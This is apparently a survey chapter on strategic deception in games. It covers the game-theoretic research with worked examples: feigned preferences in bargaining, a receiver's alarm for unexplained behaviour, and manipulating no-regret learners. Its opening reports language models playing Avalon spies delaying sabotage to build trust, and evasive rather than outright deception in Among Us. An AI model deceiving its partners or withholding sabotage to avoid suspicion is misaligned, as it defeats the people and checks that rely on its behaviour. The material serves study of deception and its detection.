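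Some language models playing as spies hold back from sabotage early in the game without being specially trained to do so. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) ran 188 games of Avalon between copies of GPT-5.1 and varied how long the model reasoned before acting. With medium or high reasoning effort, spies let early missions pass in 9 of 12 five-player games. With low effort, they did so in none of six games in the same experiment and in 27 of 76 others. Twelve games are too few to measure the effect precisely. Language models may also avoid statements that others could disprove when they deceive in conversation. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites a finding that their deception in the game *Among Us* consists mostly of evasive or ambiguous remarks, with few outright lies.

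Most of Ellawela's players also remembered earlier games. In a series of 50 games, the two players with the best reputations after game 20 joined 46% more missions in the remaining games than the two with the worst. But players got new roles each game, so those who had been loyal before were no more likely to be loyal now. Remembering how someone behaves as a spy could help, but general trust in a player only gives that player an advantage when they become a spy. Some of the agents noticed the problem, and one warned in game 35 that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

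## Bargaining with a partner who may be feigning

People in a negotiation usually know who is on which side, but they hide how much they want the deal. In AIhub's *AI and Theory of Mind* (2026), computer scientist Nitay Alon recalls asking his four-year-old son whether he would rather watch television or hear a bedtime story. The boy guessed that his father was looking for something to threaten to take away, so he reversed his true preferences, saying that he disliked television and that bedtime stories were his favourite.

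The boy had a model of his father's reasoning. An agent's *depth of mentalising* is the number of such models it can nest inside one another. A child at level −1 names his favourite without thinking about the listener. A father at level 0 believes the answer. A child at level 1 expects this and names the other option. A father at level 2 expects the reversal, so when he hears "bedtime stories" he concludes that his son prefers television.

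All these listeners can use Bayes' rule. A listener at level k updates its belief about the other agent's type, here the boy's preference, by

$$P_k(\text{type} \mid \text{action}) \propto P_{k-1}(\text{action} \mid \text{type}) \times P(\text{type})$$

The first term on the right is the probability that an agent of this type, reasoning one level lower, would take the observed action. The sign ∝ means the results are then scaled to add up to 1. The fathers at levels 0 and 2 reach opposite conclusions from the same words because they put different likelihoods into the same formula.

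The computation an agent needs grows quickly with the depth of its reasoning about a partner. With ten possible kinds of partner, it has to solve about ten planning problems at level 1 and a thousand at level 3. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that people reason to a depth of 1.6 levels on average. *AVCORP* (2026), which presents programs trained to detect deception in games, likewise describes people as reasoning mostly at the first or second level. Its detectors learn to analyze what a player wants others to believe, and why. In games held back from training, the best detector outperformed three leading language models and matched a fourth, Claude Opus 5.5.

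### A buyer who hides a preference

Alon and colleagues simulate a buyer and a seller who deal with each other once, in three steps. The buyer first walks to one of two stalls and takes an apple or an orange, gaining the fruit's value minus the distance walked. The seller sees the choice and the distances, but not how much the buyer values each fruit, and sets prices for another apple and another orange. The buyer then buys one of them. To keep the game simple, the values of the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

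A buyer at level −1 treats each step separately, so under these rules it takes the apple whenever the apple's value exceeds its distance. A seller at level 0 can use the distance the buyer walks to estimate the apple's value to the buyer. If the buyer walks 8 steps for an apple, the apple must be worth at least 8, so the seller charges just under 8 for the next one.

A buyer at level 1 anticipates this and may take the wrong fruit on purpose. Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange is 9 steps away, while the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. If we leave out the small random element in the simulated buyers' choices, its options against a level-0 seller are as follows:

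| | Honest choice | Feigned choice |
|---|---|---|
| First fruit taken | Orange | Apple |
| Gain from the first fruit | 9.5 − 9 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |
| Price of the next orange | About 9 | About 5 |
| Gain from buying the next orange | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Buyer's total | 1 | 4 |
| Seller's revenue | 9 | 5 |

Feigning costs the buyer 1 at the first step and saves it 4 at the last. The seller loses the same 4, so together they are 1 worse off.

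In the simulations, the level-1 buyer took an apple less than about two steps away regardless of how much it valued apples. It also biased its less extreme choices. When the apple is 7 steps away, an honest buyer is equally likely to take either fruit if it values the apple at 7, but the level-1 buyer was equally likely to take either only if it valued the apple at about 7.5. The seller then overestimated how much the buyer liked oranges and offered the apple at a discount.

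This buyer gets no bonus for deceiving, unlike the red soldier in Aitchison and colleagues' game, who received one for misleading others. The buyer feigns only because the seller will use its choice to set a price. Alon and colleagues stress that theory of mind, the ability to reason about other minds, does not produce deception by itself. It leads to deception here because the buyer and seller want different prices.

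*Mutual information* is the average amount, in bits, that an observer learns about a hidden preference from an action. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If choices have no random element and all preferences are equally likely, an honest buyer's choice carries 1 bit when the fruits are equally far away. It carries only 0.47 bits when the apple is 1 step away, because nine in ten honest buyers would take the apple. A level-1 buyer always takes it, as in a pooling equilibrium, so its choice carries no information. Alon and colleagues also found that feigning greatly reduced the mutual information in their noisier version, especially when one fruit was close.

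### A seller who becomes sceptical

A seller at level 2 expects the buyer to feign. When the apple is 1 step away, every type of buyer would take it, so the likelihoods are equal and the choice doesn't change the seller's belief. The seller therefore charges the same price for both fruits. As the apple gets further away, the buyer has to walk further to feign, and the seller begins to raise the apple's price, though by less than a trusting seller would.

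Beyond the halfway point, the same reasoning makes the seller more confident. A feigning buyer would now take the nearby orange, so a buyer who walks further for an apple must really like apples. A sceptical seller therefore discounts choices that take little effort to fake and gives more weight to those that take a lot.

Scepticism stops the seller from drawing false conclusions, but it can't recover information that the buyer has withheld. With the apple 1 step away and no random element, a level-0 seller earns about 5.4 on average from honest buyers and about 5 from feigning ones. A level-2 seller also earns about 5 from feigning buyers. The buyer in the table still gets its orange for about 5.

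A buyer at level 3 knows that the seller is sceptical but has little room to exploit this. It mostly behaves like a level-1 buyer, because the seller would otherwise charge heavily for the fruit it prefers. Its choices reveal slightly less in a few situations where the stalls are about equally far away. The seller's beliefs about the buyer are also much more accurate than the level-0 seller's were. Alon and colleagues suggest that deeper levels of reasoning bring diminishing returns, at least in games like this one.

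There is some evidence that people bargain deceptively too. *The Functional Architecture of the Brain Underlies Strategic Deception in Impression Management* describes classifiers built to identify strategic deceivers from their brain activity during a bargaining game. The best one was right 85.5% of the time. It scored a less impressive 0.78 on a measure that allows for unequal group sizes, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

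### Pretending to be random

The seller meets the buyer only once, so it can't test its suspicions. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) uses a longer interaction, the repeated *ultimatum game*. In each of 12 rounds, a sender proposes how to split 1 unit of money with a receiver. If the receiver accepts, both take their shares. If it refuses, neither gets anything.

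The simplest strategic sender opens with an offer of 0. It raises its offer after a refusal and lowers a positive offer after an acceptance, which it takes as a sign that it offered too much. Some of these senders insist on keeping at least 0.1, and others at least 0.5. A random sender ignores the receiver's answers.

A level 0 receiver tries to work out whether it faces a simple strategic sender or a random one. If the sender is strategic, the receiver refuses low offers until they improve. A random sender's next offer doesn't depend on the receiver's response, so refusing would only lose money. In that case the receiver accepts anything above its own minimum, which is 0 for some receivers and 0.35 for others.

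A sender at level 1 exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which a simple strategic sender would hardly ever make. The receiver concludes that the offers are random and stops refusing them. The sender then makes the lowest offer the receiver will accept, round after round.

Bayes' rule doesn't help the receiver notice that the sender isn't random. If offers come in steps of 0.1, a random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with probability 1/11, so it is as likely to make eleven offers of 0.1 in a row as any other particular sequence of eleven. The receiver has also almost ruled out the other senders it knows about, just as the Avalon player who expected constant sabotage had ruled out every pair of spies that could explain a failure.

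A receiver at level 2 recognises the sender's trick and responds with one of its own. If it would accept anything above 0, it refuses low offers as if its minimum were 0.35. The sender then believes the receiver is more demanding and raises its offers. In the simulations, this reduced the sender's advantage.

### When the partner is simpler than expected

The same level-2 receiver does badly against a simple partner. Alon and colleagues compare its mistake to reading too much into a friend's failure to wave back. The friend may not have seen you, but you might suppose that they saw you and chose to ignore you, or even followed you into the street to do so.

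When the sender really is random, a level-2 receiver takes five rounds on average to recognise this, compared with two for a level-0 receiver. The level-2 receiver needs more evidence because it also has to consider that the sender might be feigning randomness.

The level-2 receiver loses more when it meets a simple strategic sender. It considers only two kinds of sender, level-1 and random. The simple sender opens with an offer near 0, which a level-1 sender would not do, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random and accepts most of its offers. But a simple sender raises its offers only after a refusal. Without one, the offers stay low and the receiver sees nothing that would correct its belief.

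If the offers stay at 0.1, the receiver collects 1.2 over 12 rounds. If it had refused for six rounds and the sender had then offered 0.5 in each of the remaining six, it would have collected 3. In this example, the receiver earns 60% less than it could have by treating a simple partner as simple.

The loss occurs partly because the model lets a level-2 receiver consider level-1 strategic senders but no simpler ones. Suppose the receiver instead started with a 5% belief that the sender was a simple strategic one and a 95% belief that it was random. After an opening offer of 0, which random senders make only one time in 11, its belief in a simple strategic sender would rise to about 37%. If it accepted and saw another 0, that belief would rise to 86%. Alon and colleagues propose a similar remedy, in which an agent considers all the levels below its own, though this requires more computation.

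Alon and colleagues also varied how erratically the agents behaved. When choices were much noisier, a level-0 receiver could hardly tell the senders apart and was less certain when a sender fooled it by pretending to be random. A level-2 receiver no longer saw random offers as a trick and attributed them to a well-meaning but erratic sender. They conclude that, in their model, unpredictable behaviour makes a receiver suspicious only if the receiver also thinks it is intentional.

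### The proposed link to paranoia

Alon and colleagues suggest that paranoia may come from applying too much strategic reasoning to partners who have no hidden plan, although psychiatrists have often treated it as a failure to understand other minds. Their model fits especially well with the fact that paranoid beliefs can be hard to correct, because the receiver acts on its belief in a way that prevents it from seeing contrary evidence.

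Other parts of the analogy are weaker. People with paranoia believe that others intend to harm them, but the receiver that loses most believes that its partner is random and harmless. That receiver also accepts nearly everything, whereas *Conflict and cooperation in paranoia* predicts that people with more paranoid thoughts will refuse more ultimatum offers and punish others more often.

Human studies support only parts of the account. *Moral Emotions and Social Economic Games in Paranoia* reports that people with more paranoia tend to act out of distrust in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player can cooperate or betray the other. They expect a competitive opponent but are no more likely to exploit a cooperative one. They also see more harmful intent in people who divide money, whether fairly or unfairly. Ultimatum game results for people with schizophrenia are inconsistent. In some studies,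 patients accepted more unfair offers and refused more fair ones than healthy people did, while other studies found no difference in acceptance rates.

*Reduction in social learning and increased policy uncertainty about harmful intent* analysed 1,784 people in Britain with no history of mental illness who played a series of money-sharing games. Those with stronger paranoid beliefs learned less about their partners' intentions from what the partners did. This fits the idea of beliefs that resist correction, but it doesn't show that too much nested reasoning causes such beliefs.

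Alon and colleagues propose a direct test in which people play at least 12 rounds against computer senders that reason at different depths. They expect people with high paranoia to reason too deeply about simple senders but to do as well as others against deceptive ones. The second prediction is especially useful because a general difficulty in understanding others should impair performance against both kinds of sender.

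### An alarm for behaviour that no known partner would produce

A level-0 receiver could avoid the random act by reasoning two levels deeper, but it might then misread simple partners, and a deceiver could go one level deeper than that. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2024) instead keeps the receiver's shallow model and adds an alarm for behaviour that the model can't explain. This system, called ℵ (aleph), lets an agent detect that something is wrong without working out what the deceiver is doing.

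The receiver keeps a list of the partners it can model. For each one, it simulates many possible interactions and runs two tests.

The first check looks at the partner's actions. If each action is independent of the others, the receiver compares how often it has seen each one with how often this partner should produce it. If later actions depend on earlier ones, the receiver uses gzip, a program that shrinks files by finding repeated patterns. It compresses the simulated sequences and the real one, then checks whether the real one shrinks by an unusual amount. For example, twelve identical offers compress much more than a typical random sequence.

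The alarm's second test checks whether the receiver's total earnings are plausible for the partner it thinks it has met. Someone who accepts every offer from a random sender should collect about 6 units over 12 rounds, with a standard deviation of 1.1. A sender that opens with 0.3 and then offers 0.1 eleven times gives 1.4, more than four standard deviations below the average. This low total did not count as evidence under Bayes' rule, which compared only the probabilities of particular sequences.

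The receiver permanently removes a partner from the list if that partner fails either test in any round. If none are left, the alarm goes off, and the receiver stops acting on its beliefs about the partner and switches to a fixed fallback. In the ultimatum game, the fallback is to refuse every remaining offer.

### Why a sender would improve its offers

Suppose the alarm goes off after four rounds in which the sender has settled on offers of 0.1. If the receiver then refuses the next eight offers, it loses 0.8 and the sender loses 7.2. The receiver loses less by punishing a sender that makes smaller offers.

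Punishment doesn't win back any money in this game. Its value depends on the sender knowing about the alarm beforehand and changing its offers to avoid triggering it. The simulated level-1 sender can do this because it knows exactly how the tests work and can predict when they will fail.

Without the alarm, the sender kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on how much the sender insisted on keeping. With one choice of settings, the alarm reduced the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The sender still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers to pass the compression test and make some generous ones to pass the earnings test.

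Imitating a random sender well reduces what a sender can gain. Random offers average 0.5, so a sender that insists on keeping at least 0.1 still gains 0.4 per round on average by imitating them, while one that insists on keeping at least 0.5 gains nothing. This explains why the more demanding sender dealt with the receiver only when the tests were lenient. The less demanding sender kept imitating a random sender until it would have had to make offers that no longer benefited it, then set off the alarm and ended the interaction.

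A smaller gap in earnings does not necessarily mean that the receiver is better off. If the sender stops dealing, both earn nothing and the gap disappears. Alon and colleagues tried five values for each of the alarm's two settings. The receiver's average earnings ranged from almost nothing to almost 0.5 per round, depending on the combination and the sender. With some combinations, the receiver earned less than half of what it earned without an alarm. The researchers describe the outcome as fairer, though possibly less lucrative.

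### False alarms and a deceiver who knows the test

Stricter tests give a deceiver less room but also reject more honest partners. With the settings that produced the 40% reduction, the earnings test accepts roughly the middle 40% of the simulated totals. A truly random sender would therefore fail the test more than half the time if the receiver accepted all its offers. By refusing that sender for eight rounds, the receiver would give up 4 units on average, five times what it would give up by refusing eight offers of 0.1.

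A random sender can't correct this by adjusting its offers, because it ignores refusals. A deceiver who knows the test can aim for the middle of the range the test accepts. A strict test may therefore flag more honest random senders than careful imitators. The test still helps, because an imitator has to pay almost as much as the sender it imitates.

No single choice of settings worked best against every sender. The receiver can use its simulations to estimate how often familiar partners will cause false alarms, but not how often the alarm will miss a deceiver, because it has no model of one. Innocent mistakes, unusually generous offers and poor assumptions about ordinary partners can also set off the alarm. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no alarm with an estimate of how well the behaviour fits the receiver's expectations, which could make the response less severe.

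### A fallback that needs no threat

In their second game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so refusing to cooperate plays no role. In each of 12 rounds, one player chooses a row and the other chooses a column at the same time. One of two sets of payoffs applies throughout. The row player may know which, but the column player never does, and both learn what they have earned only at the end. The table shows what the column player pays the row player.

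| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

An informed row player at level −1 assumes that the column player chooses at random, so it plays the top row in game 1 and the bottom row in game 2. A level-0 column player infers the game from the row, chooses the column with a payoff of 0, and loses nothing.

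A level-1 row player can make game 1 look like game 2 by starting with the bottom row. The column player then chooses the left column, expecting to lose nothing, but loses 4 points. In the simulations, the average gap between the two players' rewards was 7 points, and the largest possible gap in one round is 8.

A level-2 column player recognizes this trick. When the row player chooses the bottom row in game 1, the column player chooses the right column and wins 2. The row player's model doesn't include a column player who understands the trick, so the row player treats the unexpected choices as mistakes and continues to lose.

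The alarm protects this would-be deceiver. A level-0 column player would hardly ever choose the right column, so a column player who does fails the row player's test of its opponent's actions. The earnings test is no use here because the payoffs are hidden. The row player then falls back on the row with the better worst case. In game 1, this is the top row, where it can't earn less than 0, while in the bottom row it could lose 2. The fallback is therefore the honest choice. The column player responds by moving to the middle column, and both earn 0.

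This fallback works even if the opponent doesn't know about it, because the row player limits its own losses instead of threatening to harm both sides. Taking the detour around a road that may be blocked is protective in the same way.

The column player can also protect itself by always choosing the right-hand column, which limits its loss to 2 per round whatever it believes. But a trick can still work on an opponent who knows about it. Suppose the row player always knows which game is being played, and plays the honest row throughout with probability 3/4 and the other row throughout with probability 1/4. A column player who knows this strategy and sees the top row is 75% sure that it is in game 1. It would then lose 3 on average by choosing the left-hand column and 1 by choosing either of the others. The row player earns at least 1 per round with this strategy against any opponent, whereas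 it would earn 0 with complete honesty.

### Would the receiver really refuse?

The receiver's threat to refuse offers is less credible in the ultimatum game. Once the alarm has gone off, a receiver that cares only about money does better by accepting 0.1 than by refusing it, particularly in the last round, when refusing can't influence later offers. A sender who expected the receiver to accept after all would have little reason to fear the alarm. Alon and colleagues avoid this problem by programming the receiver to refuse and letting the sender know this.

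A software agent could commit to refusing if others could inspect its code or had seen it refuse before. An agent that meets a partner only once can't build a reputation for refusing. Partners who don't know about the commitment will trigger a refusal without meaning to, and both sides will lose.

People sometimes reject offers even when no program commits them to doing so. *Moral Emotions and Social Economic Games in Paranoia* reports that healthy players consistently give up money to reject offers they consider very unfair, such as those below 30%. Researchers attribute this to sensitivity to unfairness or a wish to punish. This tendency makes a threat to reject very low offers believable, but a sender who offers 35% while pretending to choose at random would probably avoid rejection.

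These refusals don't show that people use anything like the alarm. People can reject a low offer because they dislike it, even if they expected it. Alon and colleagues suggest that people may detect deception by noticing unexpected behaviour, without working through several levels of reasoning. However, their evidence that this protects a shallow reasoner comes entirely from simulated agents, which know the rules, start with shared beliefs and keep the same type throughout. Real negotiators may change what they want partway through, which could set off the same alarm without any deception.

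## A repeated game against a learner that relies on past averages

Unlike the bargainers in the last section, many automated bidders and pricing programs don't try to work out what kind of partner they face. They record what each option would have earned so far and favour the ones that did well. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that bids in frequent online advertising auctions often move in cycles and look as if algorithms had produced them. Relying on the record works well in an environment that doesn't react to the learner, but an opponent who knows the rule can choose its moves partly to influence the record.

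### Regret and multiplicative weights

Suppose a learner chooses one of k actions in each of T rounds, and afterwards sees what every action would have paid. Its average regret is

$$\text{Regret}_T = \frac{1}{T}\left[\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_t)\right]$$

Here u_t(a) is the payoff of action a in round t, and a_t is the action the learner chose. A learner is *no-regret* if this average shrinks to zero as T grows, whatever the payoffs are.

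The simplest rule, *follow the leader*, always picks the action with the highest total score so far. If an opponent can predict each choice and give the chosen action 0 points and the other action 1, the learner scores nothing, although playing the better of the two actions every round would have averaged at least half a point. Hartline shows that every rule without randomness has this weakness.

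*Multiplicative weights* adds the randomness. If U(a) is an action's total so far and payoffs lie between 0 and h, the learner plays a with probability proportional to

$$(1+\varepsilon)^{U(a)/h}$$

The learning rate ε determines how strongly the learner reacts to differences between totals. With ε = 1 and h = 1, actions with totals of 5, 3 and 0 have weights of 32, 8 and 1, so the learner plays them with probabilities of 78%, 20% and 2%. With a suitable learning rate, average regret is at most 2h√(ln k / T). For three actions (k = 3) whose payoffs span 2 points (h = 2), this bound is 0.13 after 1,000 rounds and 0.013 after 100,000.

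Multiplicative weights is a *mean-based* rule. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, call a learner mean-based if it rarely plays an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. In a game of T rounds, if the gap exceeds γT, the learner plays the worse action with probability at most γ, where γ approaches zero as T grows. Several other popular rules are also mean-based, including one for learners that see only the payoff of the action they chose.

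### What open play can earn

A manipulator's gain from misleading such a learner is how much more it earns than it could honestly. The usual benchmark for honest earnings is the *Stackelberg value*, the most a player can earn by announcing a fixed, possibly random strategy to which the other player best responds.

Deng and colleagues prove that a manipulator can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner without announcing anything. The manipulator plays the same mixture of actions every round, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the learner's best, and the learner discovers this from experience. The proof assumes that for each of the learner's actions, no other action or mixture of other actions always does at least as well.

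The guarantee can fail when there is more than one learner. D'Andrea (2022), in *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, gives an example with two learners who each earn 1 if they both choose their first option or both choose their second. A third player earns 1 if the learners settle on the second option and nothing if they settle on the first, but has only one possible action and so cannot influence them. The learners can stay on the first option forever without regret.

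### A game with three columns

Deng and colleagues then give a game in which a manipulator can earn much more than the Stackelberg value against one mean-based learner. Hartline presents a simplified version of the same game. The manipulator chooses a row and the learner a column. Each cell lists the manipulator's payoff first, then the learner's.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, e | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
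| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The number e is small and positive. The manipulator earns something only when it plays Down and the learner plays Right. But a learner that expects Down will choose Mid.

Suppose the manipulator announces that it will play Up with probability q. If q is below 1/2, the learner chooses Mid and the manipulator loses 2. If q is between 1/2 and 1/(1 + e), the learner chooses Right and the manipulator earns 2 − 4q, which is at most 0. If q is higher, the learner chooses Left and the manipulator earns 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

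Let e be 0.1 and the game last 1,000 rounds. The manipulator plays Up 500 times and then Down 500 times. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the learner always plays the column with the highest total, starting with Left.

| Rounds | Manipulator plays | Learner plays | Manipulator earns | Learner earns | Totals for Left, Mid and Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Up | Left | 0 | 50 | 50, −500, 0 |
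| 501–550 | Down | Left | 0 | −50 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Down | Right | 900 | 0 | −450, 0, 0 |

The manipulator earns 900, which is about the most that any order of moves could earn against this rule.

From round 501 onwards, Mid is the best reply to the manipulator's move. But Mid lost a point in each of the first 500 rounds, and its total takes another 500 rounds to recover. Left loses its much smaller lead after only 50 rounds. In between, Right has the best record, although it has never been the best reply to either row. The learner sees every move correctly and its totals are accurate, but they are out of date because a move from round 10 counts as much as one from round 900.

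If the learner counted only the last 100 rounds, Mid would take the lead after about 50 rounds of Down, and the manipulator would have earned about 80 by then. However, a rule like this loses the no-regret guarantee because it has no randomness, so an opponent can predict it.

The learner in the table earns 0 over the whole game. Always playing Mid or always playing Right would also have earned 0, and always playing Left would have lost 450, so the learner has no regret. But it could have earned 450 by playing Mid in every round where it played Right. Ordinary regret doesn't include this loss because it compares the learner only with a single action played throughout. *Swap regret*, which is calculated separately for the rounds in which the learner played each action, would include it.

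The learner also does no worse than it would if the manipulator openly played each row half the time, because its best responses to that mixture earn 0 too. A learner that compared only its own earnings with that outcome would not detect a problem.

### How far the result extends

A learner using multiplicative weights moves between columns more gradually. With the learning rate that Hartline recommends for 1,000 rounds, it plays Mid or Right about 43% of the time in the first half, and the manipulator loses 2 in each of those rounds. The same plan earns the manipulator about 260 instead of 900. Over 100,000 rounds, with the learning rate adjusted to match, the manipulator earns nearly 80,000 out of a possible 90,000. The slow learner is therefore harder to exploit in a short game, but this protection weakens as the game gets longer.

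The manipulator doesn't need to know the learning rate. Deng and colleagues prove that the plan works in the long run against every mean-based learner, as long as the manipulator chooses e to suit how closely the learner follows its totals.

They also identify games in which no such plan exists. In a *constant-sum* game, the learner loses whatever the manipulator gains, so a bound on the learner's regret also limits what the manipulator can gain. A no-regret learner with only two actions is safe too, because low regret then implies low swap regret.

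For other games, Deng and colleagues treat the learner's totals as a position that the manipulator can steer. Only the differences between totals matter, so the totals for three actions can be plotted as a point on a plane. The plane has three regions, one for each action, and the learner plays the action whose region contains the point. Each move by the manipulator pushes the point in a particular direction. In the game above, the manipulator pushes it deep into the Left region without losing anything, then back across the Right region, where the manipulator earns 2 at every step. They leave open how to find the best route in general.

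### A seller and a buyer who learns

Researchers first studied mean-based learning in a market. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao, Schneider and Weinberg, 2018) considers one seller and one buyer whose value for the item varies from round to round. An honest seller can earn at most the monopoly revenue, which is the Stackelberg value here. Hartline reports that against a mean-based buyer, the seller can extract the full surplus, which is everything the item is worth to the buyer.

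A simplified example, not taken from Braverman and colleagues, shows how past averages make this possible. It assumes that the seller can charge any price. The item is worth 2 to the buyer in half of 1,000 rounds and 1 in the other half, and it costs the seller nothing. The buyer must decide whether to take the item before learning the price, much as an automated bidder submits a bid before learning what it will pay. It keeps separate totals of its gains and losses for high-value and low-value rounds, and takes the item as long as it has a net gain from that kind of round.

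The seller gives the item away for 800 rounds and then charges 10. By round 800, the buyer has gained 800 in high-value rounds and 400 in low-value rounds. It now loses 8 on each high-value purchase, and its earlier gains are enough to keep it buying in all 100 remaining high-value rounds. It loses 9 on each low-value purchase, so it stops buying in low-value rounds after 45 purchases.

| Pricing | Seller's revenue | Buyer's gain |
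|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Always 2 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Free for 800 rounds, then 10 | 1,450 | −5 |

The item is worth 1,500 to the buyer over the whole game, so the seller gets nearly all of that value. If the seller gave the item away for 980 rounds and then charged 100, revenue would rise to about 1,500. The buyer again has almost no regret, since it would have earned 0 by never taking the item.

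A fixed price can't achieve this, because a price low enough for the low-value rounds leaves the buyer a profit in the high-value ones. By changing the price, the seller takes back that profit later. A buyer who saw the price before deciding would take the free items and refuse the expensive ones.

*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) lists later work that found effective strategies in related markets. These include strategies for sellers who face several learning buyers, employers who set contracts for a learning worker, and informed parties who choose what to reveal to a learning audience.

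### The deception bonus

In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) call play non-deceptive if it follows a fixed mixed strategy that the opponent knows, so randomising to keep the opponent guessing doesn't count as deception. Deception means behaving in one way to shape the opponent's expectations and then profiting by behaving in another. Their example is the pool shark, who plays badly until someone agrees to play for money. A change of strategy is not necessarily deceptive, and neither is a free trial followed by a higher price, because either can be done openly.

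The *deception bonus* is what the best sequence of moves earns against a particular learner, minus the Stackelberg value for the same number of rounds. In the three-column game, it is about 900 against a learner that follows the leader. Ornik and Topcu count any use of knowledge about an observer's beliefs as deception, and their definition has no such benchmark.

The bonus can be zero even when the manipulator would like to mislead the learner. In one of Ahmadi and colleagues' games, the manipulator could earn 10 if the learner chose the second column. But the first column gives the learner 1 whatever the manipulator does, and the second gives it nothing. No history of play will make the second column look better to the learner, so the manipulator earns 1 per round by playing honestly.

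In other games, the bonus grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In matching pennies, for example, both players choose heads or tails, and the learner wins a point from the manipulator if the choices match and loses one if they don't. Open play earns 0 on average. A learner that follows the leader, and picks heads when the totals are tied, plays heads first. The manipulator plays tails, so the learner switches to tails, and the manipulator switches to heads. This ties the totals again, so the pattern repeats. The manipulator wins every round, or 1,000 points in 1,000 rounds.

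This doesn't contradict Deng and colleagues' proof that manipulation gains nothing in constant-sum games, because their proof is about no-regret learners and follow the leader is not one. In matching pennies, the manipulator gains because it can predict the learner exactly. Under the regret bound given earlier, a learner using multiplicative weights would lose at most about 105 points in the same 1,000 rounds. Randomising largely solves the problem of predictability, but not the problem of out-of-date totals in the three-column game.

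Ahmadi and colleagues also measured the bonus in 500 random games per setting, with each payoff drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The learner followed the leader. The average bonus was much larger in *zero-sum* games, where the players' payoffs add up to 0, than in games where their payoffs were independent. As the number of actions increased, the bonus grew in zero-sum games but stayed low in the others. In both, it grew roughly in line with the number of rounds.

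They conclude that deception tends to help the deceiver in competitive settings but gives little advantage when the players can benefit together. That holds for the learner they tested, but the large bonus in zero-sum games would mostly disappear against a no-regret learner. The low bonus in the other games suggests that opportunities like the one in the three-column game are uncommon when payoffs are random. In a market, though, a seller who sets the prices can create such an opportunity.

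### Finding the best plan

A manipulator that always chooses the move with the highest immediate reward can do poorly, because a move that earns nothing now may change what the learner does next. The manipulator may also have to plan far ahead. Ahmadi and colleagues describe a game in which the manipulator can earn a reward only when several of the learner's totals cancel out exactly. Each of the manipulator's moves changes the totals by a different prime number. With the primes 11, 13, 17 and 19, the first reward can't come before round 12,901, even though the manipulator has only five actions.

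The manipulator can plan easily when it has few actions. Multiplicative weights and follow the leader both depend only on how often the manipulator has played each action, not on the order, so the manipulator can work out the best way to reach each combination of counts, starting with the shortest histories and adding one move at a time. With two actions and 1,000 rounds, there are about 500,000 combinations, which a computer can check quickly, but with ten actions there are more than 10²³, which is too many to check.

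Planning is also easier against a learner with a short memory. Ahmadi and colleagues' exact method then takes time proportional to the length of the game, but that time grows very quickly with the length of the memory. For longer memories, they give a faster method that earns at least half as much as the best plan.

Assos and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast method can reliably find a near-best plan against multiplicative weights in large games in general. In some games, a fast method's plan will fall short of the best one by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They show that a fast method that reliably found near-best plans could also solve a version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. P = NP would mean that thousands of problems that seem to need an impractical amount of searching have fast solutions,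 which most computer scientists doubt.

*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the result to a broad class of mean-based learners. It also lets the manipulator choose a mixture of actions in each round, which makes planning easier in some one-shot games but doesn't help here. In the paper's construction, the manipulator prepares a point in a network and then collects a reward from it. If it prepares two points that are directly connected, the learner's totals start to favour an "alarm" action that gives the manipulator no reward. To do well, the manipulator has to find a large set of points with no direct connections between them, and finding even a moderately large set is computationally hard.

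Zero-sum games are much easier against a no-regret learner. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that if the manipulator gives the best reply to the learner's current mixture in each round, its total falls short of the best possible one by no more than the bound on the learner's regret. Against follow the leader, however, Ahmadi and colleagues prove that it is hard to earn even a fixed fraction of the best total in zero-sum games. The results are compatible because a learner that follows the leader can lose far more than a no-regret learner, so a good plan can gain much more. Ahmadi and colleagues leave open whether planning remains hard when the payoffs are whole numbers that are small compared with the number of rounds.

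### When the manipulator doesn't know the rule

These planning methods assume that the manipulator knows how the learner learns. Ahmadi and colleagues also consider a manipulator that has only a list of rules the learner might use, all with the same memory length m. It works out a good plan for each rule and then treats the plans as the arms of a bandit. It tries them, compares their rewards, and gradually finds one that works.

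This method earns at least half of what the best plan would earn against the real learner, minus a loss that grows with √(nmT), where n is the number of possible rules, m is the length of the learner's memory in rounds, and T is the number of rounds in the game. If we ignore the constant factor, five rules and a memory of ten rounds give a loss of about 220 over 1,000 rounds and 2,200 over 100,000, so the loss per round falls from 0.22 to 0.022. The method needs a neutral action that gives both players a payoff of zero. The manipulator plays this action m times between attempts to clear the learner's memory.

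A manipulator that experiments this way is itself learning from another agent's actions, so that agent could mislead it. Assos and colleagues cite an impossibility result for a related case, in which the manipulator lacks information and the learner acts strategically.

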